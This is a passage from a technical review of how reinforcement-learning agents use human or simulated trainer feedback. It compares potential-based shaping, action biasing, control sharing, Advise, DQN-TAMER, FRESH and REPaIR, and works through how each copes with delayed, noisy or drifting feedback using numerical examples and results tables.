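The agent turns left because the expert praised it for going right. Later shaping rewards compensate for the −0.5, but by then the potential has usually fallen further. As long as the advice is positive and the potential is still falling, the agent adds back a number more negative than those it has already been compensated for.

When the potential over actions is fixed, adding it back to the learned values initially favors the trainer's preferred actions. DPBA's potential starts at zero and has the reversed sign, so adding it back counts against those actions instead. Once Q′ and Φ have both settled, Q′ + Φ equals the ordinary action value, and the advice has no effect on the agent's choices.

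### What a changing standard does to DPBA

Without the correction, the agent optimizes a mixture of the task reward and the trainer's most recent standard. The potential follows the latest signals, so feedback from a tired trainer at the end of a session influences the final policy more than careful feedback from the beginning. If the program keeps learning the potential after the trainer leaves and treats silence as zero advice, the potential gradually decays to zero and the agent returns to the task reward. The advice then does no lasting harm, but only because the potential no longer reflects it.

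With the correction, drift causes a different problem, and the sum over future advice magnifies it. Suppose the trainer becomes stricter during a long task, and the average score per step falls from 0.8 to 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the potential moves from about −8 to −3. An action value learned in the lenient period includes +8 to offset the old potential. If the potential comes from a model that generalises, the new value of −3 applies to this action even if the agent hasn't taken it since. Adding back −3 instead of −8 overestimates the action's value by 5, in a task where the real differences between actions may be a few tenths. The agent discovers the error when it tries the action again, but it may have to do so in many states.

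A designer cannot remove this with a constant adjustment. Müller and Kudenko shift the whole potential to suit the agent's starting values, which works because the potential then stays fixed, but a trainer whose general level of praise changes keeps shifting it.

### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' own solution leaves the reward alone. In policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns ordinary action values Q from the environment reward and learns Φ separately from the reversed advice. It combines them only when it chooses, taking the action with the highest

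Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since Φ is the negative of the expected future advice, subtracting it favours actions that lead to praise. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the agent follows the task values alone, so the advice cannot affect the policy it converges to.

In the four-cell grid, PIES found the best policy with the bad expert. With the good expert, it learned slightly faster than plain SARSA. Its speed advantage was clearer in the 20-by-20 grid and the pole-balancing task, which used only good advice. All the advice came from programs rather than human trainers.

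The comparison favours PIES because Behboudian and colleagues chose C according to the quality of the advice. They used C = 50 with the good expert and C = 5 with the bad one, so the bad advice had gone by the sixth episode. Someone who knew in advance that the advice was bad would not use it at all. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) themselves point out in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* that a good schedule depends on knowing whether the advice is good, which in general nobody knows beforehand.

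They propose that the agent find out during training whether the advice is worth following. In the simplest version, it decides at random before each episode whether to follow the advice or its own task values. Once the average return from following the advice falls below the average from its own values, it permanently drops the advice. It never drops its own values, so it can still find the best policy. Satsangi and Behboudian note that an unlucky run of episodes could make it discard a good adviser.

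Two more elaborate versions use confidence limits on the future return of each option. They assume that an option's expected return never falls as the agent uses it more, which is reasonable for a learning agent with a constant adviser. A trainer whose advice starts out sound but gets worse as they tire would violate this assumption.

Drift is also a problem for any fixed schedule, because the schedule weights feedback by when it arrives and not by how good it is. Fading suits a trainer who starts out alert and grows careless, but if a trainer first rewards rough attempts and later corrects the details, those corrections have little effect because they arrive when ξ is close to zero.

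Fading can also remove help that the agent still needs. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested fading in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring unfamiliar screens. They reduced the bonus steadily to zero by the middle of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. This is only indirect evidence about human trainers, because the bonus came from a program that measures novelty, and the method was a modified form of PIES that scaled the bonus itself and had no separate Φ. It does show that an agent can depend on extra rewards long after the start of training.

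Two other corrections in the same study failed. Both let the agent keep each bonus for a while and subtract it later, adjusted for discounting. One waits until the end of the episode. To cancel a bonus received 1,000 steps earlier at γ = 0.99, it must subtract about 23,000 times the original amount, and agents trained this way never scored a point. The other worked best when it subtracted each bonus after a single step, but agents still scored less than they did with the uncorrected bonus.

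Forbes and colleagues' method compares each bonus with the agent's current value estimates and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which actions look best. All versions of the method finished with higher scores than the faded bonus. The best one introduced the adjustment gradually, because the agent's estimates are poor early in training. A similar check could in principle limit the effect of a trainer's mistakes, but it would be weakest at the beginning, when the agent relies on the trainer most. Forbes and colleagues did not test their method with human feedback.

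### A potential updated in batches

In the robot-arm experiments they published in June 2026, Müller and Kudenko trained the potential while the agent was learning. Every 4,000 steps, their program drew 20 random pairs of images from the agent's experience, had the vision-language model compare the images in each pair, and retrained the potential on all the answers so far. A run of a million steps used about 5,000 judgements. When they varied the number of pairs per batch, five gave the slowest learning, while 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results.

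After each update, the program used the new potential to recalculate the shaping reward for every step in its memory. This is the safe method by Bahrpeyma's distinction, because both terms of each reward come from the same version of the potential. The potential also applies to states rather than actions, so the agent has nothing to add back when it chooses an action. The design avoids both the late-press mistake and the flaw in DPBA, but it does not allow direct advice about actions.

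The judgements were right between 48 and 75 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Many of the errors reflected a bias towards the second image. In four of the seven tasks, the model chose that image in at least 80 per cent of comparisons, even though Müller and Kudenko showed it every pair in both orders. During training, the program put the images in random order, so the bias favoured good and bad positions equally and mainly weakened the potential. A human trainer's habits are harder to neutralise, because nobody can shuffle the events in a live session so that late presses fall equally on good and bad actions.

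The experiments did not involve a human trainer or test drift. The same model answered the same question throughout, so the potential changed only because the program collected more answers and the agent reached new positions. Even so, Müller and Kudenko suspect that the frequent changes in the shaping reward may hinder convergence, and they suggest designing agents that allow for them.

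## Is it safer to let feedback guide the choice of action than to turn it into reward?

Action biasing and control sharing did best in Knox and Stone's tests with finished trainer models. Both methods use the trainer's scores only to choose actions, not to change the reward.

### What stays out of the values

With action biasing, the agent takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)

where β is the weight of the trainer model. With control sharing, it takes the model's favourite action with probability β and otherwise chooses by its own values. Either way, it updates Q from the environment reward alone. A wrong model can still make the agent pace between two cells, but pacing earns no reward, so the learned values never come to favour it.

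How well this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning updates each value towards the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. SARSA uses the value of the action the agent takes next, so the trainer's mistakes indirectly affect the learned values. Suppose a wrong model makes the agent turn back in cell 2 of the corridor half the time. With γ = 0.9, SARSA learns a value of 0.68 for stepping right in cell 1, although the step is worth 0.81 under the best policy. The lower value is correct for the agent's current behaviour and recovers when the model loses its influence.

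Action biasing needs a schedule that shrinks the feedback model's weight β, much as PIES fades out its advice, because the model's influence does not fade by itself. Suppose the model scores "left" at +1 and "right" at −1 in cell 2. The true values favor "right" by 0.17 and the weighted scores favor "left" by 2β, so the agent turns back whenever β is above 0.085, however well it has learned the task. A fixed potential over actions needs no such schedule, because experience offsets it even at a constant weight.

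The agent also has to keep exploring. Suppose a short route to a goal is worth 0.90 and a long one 0.73, the agent's estimates all start at zero, and the model rates the long route higher. While β is large, the agent takes only the long route and learns its value. When β reaches zero, the agent compares 0.73 with its starting estimate of 0 for the short route and stays on the long one. Random exploration or optimistic starting estimates would correct this.

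Control sharing cannot rule out an action so completely, because the agent still follows its own policy on the remaining steps. But even a small β is risky in a task where one wrong move ends the episode. If β is 0.05 and the model is wrong one time in ten, about 63 per cent of 200-step episodes will include at least one mistake forced by the model.

These methods are therefore safer for the final policy than for the agent's behavior during training. A mistaken score in a potential function doesn't change much until it has affected the learned values, but with action biasing it may cause a robot to make the wrong move on its next step.

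### A weight that follows the trainer

Reducing the weight β after every episode works when the trainer has finished giving feedback. In 2012, Knox and Stone wanted people to be able to step in at any point while the agent was learning, so β had to be high in situations the person had recently trained and low elsewhere.

Their agent keeps a trace eᵢ, between 0 and 1, for each feature of the situation. While training is switched on, the trace rises by 0.2 times the feature's current strength fᵢ, up to a maximum of 1. While training is off, every trace shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The weight in the current situation is

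β = c × Σ eᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

where c is the largest weight allowed. Suppose the person trains the agent for three steps in a state whose three features have strengths 1, 0.5 and 0. The traces become 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the weight in that state is (0.6 + 0.15)/1.5 = 0.5 times the maximum. In a state with strengths 0, 0.5 and 1, it is only 0.1 times the maximum.

This weight measures how recent the training is, not how accurate it is. The traces rise whenever training is switched on, even if the trainer presses nothing. A tired trainer who forgets to switch it off therefore gives the model more influence in states that nobody is judging. The method works better when the trainer's standards change, because old judgements lose influence in states the trainer has not revisited.

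Knox and Stone tested the method on Mountain Car and pole balancing, with one of them as the trainer. Training began either in the first episode or after the agent had learned alone for 20 or 25 episodes. Each combination of task, method and starting time had only three runs, too few for statistical significance. Still, action biasing and control sharing both earned more reward than SARSA(λ) in every case. Even in the least clear case, control sharing on the pole task with a late start, the agent earned almost twice as much.

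Training from the first episode gave the most reward over a whole run, but learning alone first also helped. When Knox and Stone compared the agents over equal numbers of episodes from the moment training began, those that had first learned alone did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, despite receiving fewer episodes of training.

Control sharing can make the trainer's job harder because the agent switches abruptly between two policies. It may take several good and bad actions in quick succession, which is when late feedback does the most damage.

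Knox and Stone also describe a method by Sridharan that sets the weight according to how often the trainer model and the agent's own values agree on the best action. This checks the trainer's accuracy, but the agent's values are a poor standard early in training.

### Labels as evidence

Both methods turn feedback into a score and need a weight to make it comparable with the action values. In 2013, Griffith and colleagues proposed treating each signal as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, uses an approach they call policy shaping.

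Advise describes the trainer by two numbers. The feedback likelihood L is the probability that the trainer responds to an action, and the feedback consistency C is the probability that a response agrees with the best policy. If Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose a state has two actions, left and right, and exactly one is best. The action "right" has three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and "left" has no labels. With C = 0.8, the probability that "right" is best is

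0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 98.5 per cent

With C = 0.55, the same labels give only about 65 per cent. Each extra label multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 when C = 0.8 and 1.22 when C = 0.55. A trainer with C = 0.55 would need a lead of 21 labels to make the agent as confident as three labels do at C = 0.8. That lead grows by only one for every ten labels on average, so reaching it would take about 210 labels.

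With more than two actions, Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer has a single best action in mind. Labels on the other actions then count too, and the weight of action a is

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The agent also uses Bayesian Q-learning to estimate from its own experience how likely each action is to be best. This method stores a probability distribution for each action's value instead of a single number. The agent then multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results to add up to 1.

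Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident from experience that "left" is best, while the three labels favour "right". The combined probability of "right" is 88 per cent if C = 0.8 and 17 per cent if C = 0.55. If further experience raises the agent's confidence in "left" to 99.99 per cent, the probability of "right" falls below 1 per cent even with C = 0.8. A fixed number of labels has less influence as experience accumulates, so the designer does not need a schedule for fading out the feedback.

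This balance requires the agent to judge its own uncertainty well. Griffith and colleagues found that Bayesian Q-learning becomes confident too quickly, so they had to tune its exploration by hand. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels still converts feedback into a value. That is true, but the count has a definite meaning as evidence, whereas the size of a reward for "right" is arbitrary.

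### Advise with four simulated trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5-by-5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The trainer was a program that was given one best action for every state. It gave feedback with probability L, and the feedback was correct with probability C.

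The table gives the total reward over 300 episodes, averaged over 500 runs and scaled by the maximum possible in each game. Zero means no improvement on Bayesian Q-learning without feedback, and a negative number means feedback made the agent worse.

| Trainer | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
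| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

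Griffith and colleagues printed the original table in both the full paper and a short version, with the values of L and C for reduced consistency and reduced frequency swapped. In their text and learning curves, C = 0.55 for reduced consistency. They also cite the column with −2.87 as the most extreme failure under inconsistent feedback, so the column names appear to be right and the L and C values beneath them swapped.

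Advise did best in six of the eight cases and never fell noticeably below the learner without feedback. Control sharing fell below it in three cases, so guiding the choice of action is not safe by itself. With C = 0.55, the trainer's favourite action is often wrong, and control sharing keeps choosing it while the weight on feedback stays high.

The comparison favoured Advise in one respect, because the program gave it the true value of C. Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods for the ideal trainer and kept those settings for the other three trainers. They show that this mattered for action biasing in Pac-Man, where a large reward for each "right" label helped with the moderate trainer but did great harm with the inconsistent one. The best setting for the inconsistent trainer was to ignore the feedback.

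The reward-shaping method added raw feedback to the reward without using a potential function, so its results do not show how potential-based shaping would have performed. Griffith and colleagues had to make the reward for each feedback label very small to avoid endless loops in Frogger. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost arrived.

Weights that fade over time showed another weakness in a larger version of Frogger, with four cars and 33,360 states. Advise still improved learning, but the other three methods had almost no effect. They reduced the influence of feedback at every step, at a rate chosen for the small game, and the agent took much longer to learn the larger one. Advise needed no retuning because its parameter C describes the trainer, not the task.

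### When the agent misjudges the trainer

Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong estimates of C. The true value was 0.8, and the trainer responded half the time. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as it did without feedback. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned faster than it did with the correct value.

Overestimating C worked because the agent received many labels in a small game. At C = 1, any majority of labels makes the agent certain, and with several labels per action the majority is usually right. If feedback is so rare that most actions receive only one label, the agent will be certain and wrong about one labelled action in five. It will then never select an action it has wrongly rejected, so it may never discover the mistake. Griffith and colleagues warn of this risk and advise choosing the closest overestimate of C.

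They left it to later work to estimate C during training and to match late signals to the right actions. If a trainer tires, C falls during the session, so a single estimate will be too low at first and too high later.

### Simulating delay and departure

*DQN-TAMER* added some of the missing faults in 2018. One neural network, a deep Q-network (DQN), learns the task from the environment reward by Q-learning, and another learns the trainer model. The agent adds their outputs only when it chooses an action, so this is action biasing with neural networks. The trainer model's weight is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps, regardless of how good the feedback is.

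In the *DQN-TAMER* simulations, an agent learned to find its way through an 8-by-8 maze or to pick up and deliver a taxi passenger. A program approved every step that brought the agent closer to the target and disapproved of all others. In runs with delay, 30 per cent of signals arrived immediately, 60 per cent one step late and 10 per cent two steps late. The agent assumed that all three delays were equally likely.

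Adding the feedback to the reward helped the maze agent learn faster than DQN alone when there was no delay, but not when there was one. This is unsurprising because, with delay, the method credited 70 per cent of the signals to the wrong step. DQN-TAMER did best whether or not there was a delay, but the range of delays it assumed included all the real ones, so the experiment did not test a trainer who is slower than the designer expects.

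In another test, the trainer left after 30 episodes. An agent that had only a trainer model stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment reward. An environment reward compensates for a trainer's departure more directly than for any other fault in live feedback.

Feedback with the wrong sign appeared only in a demonstration with a small robot car. A camera-based system classified a person's facial expressions as approval or disapproval and got about 15 per cent of them backwards. The car still learned to get through a maze, but the paper reports no comparison with other methods, so it is unclear how much the errors impaired its learning.

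The simulated trainer also made mistakes that its designers may not have intended. When a wall blocks the direct route, a correct detour can increase the straight-line distance to the goal, and the program would give it negative feedback every time. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* raises the broader objection that human feedback is mostly positive, depends on the agent's current policy and changes over time, while a rule based on distance has none of these properties.

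### Filtering doubtful feedback

Two methods from 2020 try to separate reliable feedback from unreliable feedback. One of them, *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), still adds feedback to the reward. A person watches recordings of the agent's play, slowed down if necessary, and labels states and actions as good or bad. The person can also answer "not sure", which keeps some guesses out of the data.

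Ten small networks, each trained on a different random sample of the labels, then predict the best action. If their predictions agree closely enough and the agent takes that action, it receives a bonus of 0.2. A second group of ten networks does the same for states, with a bonus of 0.1.

In the Atari game Bowling, the agent scored 187 on average, compared with about 154 for a human expert and 70.5 for a deep Q-learning agent without feedback. In Skiing, it matched the human expert. With one network instead of ten, the Bowling agent scored below the human expert and its results varied more. The best thresholds discarded only about 3 per cent of the action predictions and 15 per cent of the state predictions. Averaging over ten networks may therefore have helped as much as discarding doubtful predictions did.

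Agreement among the networks shows only that the labels are consistent. If a person always mislabels one situation, all ten networks can learn the same mistake. The bonuses could also make the agent go in circles. To discourage this, Xiao and colleagues penalised the agent whenever the screen hardly changed, and they suggested a potential-based version of the bonuses as future work.

The other method checks the trainer against the environment reward. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, point out that a trainer's errors often depend on the state. For instance, a person who does not know how far a robot's arm can bend may give good advice except near its limits. A single estimate of C would then be too low in most states and too high in a few.

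For each action and label, the REPaIR filter records the highest total reward from any episode in which the action received that label. It then rescales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The trust score is the rescaled total for a "good" label and 1 minus that total for a "bad" label. The filter keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and discards the rest.

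Suppose recorded episode totals range from −110 to +94. If an action labelled "good" has appeared in an episode that totalled 80, its trust is 190/204 = 0.93, so the filter keeps the label. If the action's best episode totalled −105, its trust is 0.02, and the filter changes the label to "bad".

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated task in which an agent had to place six objects in two bins. The simulated trainer was right about every action in some states and wrong about every action in the others. They added the filter to three methods (control sharing, action biasing and Advise) and compared each filtered method with ten unfiltered versions of it, each set to a different level of trust in the trainer. The table shows the share of unfiltered versions that did significantly worse than the filtered method, followed by the share that did significantly better.

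| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% / 20% | 70% / 20% | 50% / 40% |
| 20% | 70% / 20% | 70% / 10% | 60% / 0% |
| 40% | 80% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 60% | 0% / 40% | 30% / 40% | 50% / 30% |
| 80% | 0% / 40% | 30% / 30% | 50% / 20% |
| 100% | 30% / 50% | 10% / 60% | 60% / 30% |

The filter helped most when the trainer was wrong in most states. With a mostly reliable trainer, it often did no better than a fixed level of trust and sometimes did worse, because it also rejected correct labels. The dog-training participants in Loftin and colleagues' experiments made mistakes on fewer than one press in ten, which is close to the bottom of the table.

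REPaIR also needs good episodes before it can identify correct feedback. Early in training, when the agent has not yet reached the goal and most needs the trainer, the filter is least reliable because a correct "good" label on an action from a poor episode looks like a mistake.

In a robot test, the feedback came from a camera that sometimes lost sight of a cup behind the robot's arm. Advise with the filter did better on average than Advise without it, but with only five runs of each version, the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) later addressed the same problem for human advice about which action to take. They also object to trusting the advice equally in all states.

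### Are real trainers better or worse than simulated ones?

People sometimes give better feedback than a program that applies its own standard without error. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to judge videos of Pac-Man and gave their labels to Advise, with C set to 0.7. For comparison, a program judged the same actions against one policy that always won. The table shows the average score over 1,000 games on two boards.

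| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |

The program disapproved of every action that differed from its own choice, even if the action also led to a win, while people accepted several good strategies. A simulated trainer with C = 1 may therefore be less useful than a person, although it counts as perfect in the model.

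The experiment removed most of the difficulties of live training. Pac-Man stood still after each action to give people time to respond, and everyone judged fixed videos, so nobody could raise their standards in response to an improving agent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that errors may not be independent, because a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

Independence matters greatly in Advise, because the agent's confidence grows with every label. Suppose a trainer with C = 0.8 gives ten labels to a correct action and errs at random. On average, eight are right and two wrong, and this lead of six makes the odds in favour of the action about 4,100 to 1. Now suppose the trainer never errs, but the agent still uses C = 0.8, each label arrives one step late, and the action before the correct one is always bad. All ten labels then count against the correct action,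 and the odds against it are about a million to 1.

A better estimate of C would not necessarily reveal the problem. If the agent estimates C from how well the labels agree with one another, the estimate rises because the late labels look perfectly consistent. The agent needs either a model of the delay or enough independent experience to outweigh the labels. To get that experience, it has to keep trying an action that it rates as almost certainly wrong.

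Drift causes a similar problem because Advise counts old and new labels equally. Suppose a trainer approves of a rough attempt twelve times, then raises the standard and disapproves of it every time. Twelve disapprovals are needed to bring the net count back to zero. A trainer model that keeps a running average with a step size of 0.2 would give the action a negative score after three. If Advise gave old labels less weight, the trade-off between drift and random error would return.

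Newer studies also give reasons to doubt that simulated noise resembles human error. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds random noise to ratings, which can shift a rating to a neighbouring one, but acknowledges that this may underestimate errors such as misclicks. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recordings of an agent's behaviour and, unlike the simulated raters, often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment rewards. Some of those differences may be mistakes, but others may reflect preferences that the environment reward leaves out.

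### What recent work with people adds

Recent methods still use feedback to steer exploration. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), the trainer says how to improve an action, for example "more to the left". A neural network learns to predict these corrections and then adjusts the agent's actions in every second episode, until a fixed cut-off. The agent learns its values from the environment reward, using a form of Q-learning. In the unguided episodes, it can try actions that the network would have changed.

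In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the training needed by about a third, and it took five times as many good-or-bad labels to get the same reduction. Schiavi and colleagues needed 350 to 500 corrections for a simulated four-legged robot finding its way to a goal, but almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels. Programs supplied the labels in these comparisons, because collecting enough from people was impractical. People gave the feedback only for a final navigation test on a real robot.

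Researchers disagree about when the trainer should have the most influence. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), the agent read a person's reactions from brain signals. A weight of 0.7 on this feedback gave better final performance than 0.1 or 0.4. The paper suggests starting with a low weight and raising it, the opposite of the schedules in DQN-TAMER and PIES. A rising weight lets the agent explore first and may suit a trainer who later corrects fine details. However, it gives the most influence to feedback from the end of a session, when a person is most likely to be tired.

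The timing of human feedback can also carry information that is missing from simulations in which the trainer responds at random with probability L. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people in virtual reality judge how a robot moved around them. Some gave feedback whenever they chose, and others only when the system asked. The feedback people gave when they chose matched their sense of safety better than the feedback given on request.

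Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed research on robots that learn from human feedback. Of 199 records from 2020 to 2025, only 20 involved real participants and measured effects on both the person and the robot. Ten of those 20 had fewer than 25 participants. One measured the timing of feedback, and two measured whether it was correct.

The largest live experiment covered earlier, the GUIDE study with 50 trainers, favours adding feedback to the reward. Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with a deep version of TAMER they had rebuilt for continuous actions, and Ji and Chen conclude that using live ratings directly as reward can work better in difficult visual tasks. This does not necessarily contradict Knox and Stone's ranking, because TAMER, unlike action biasing, ignores the environment reward. None of these experiments compared action biasing, Advise and a correctly implemented potential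 using the same live feedback.
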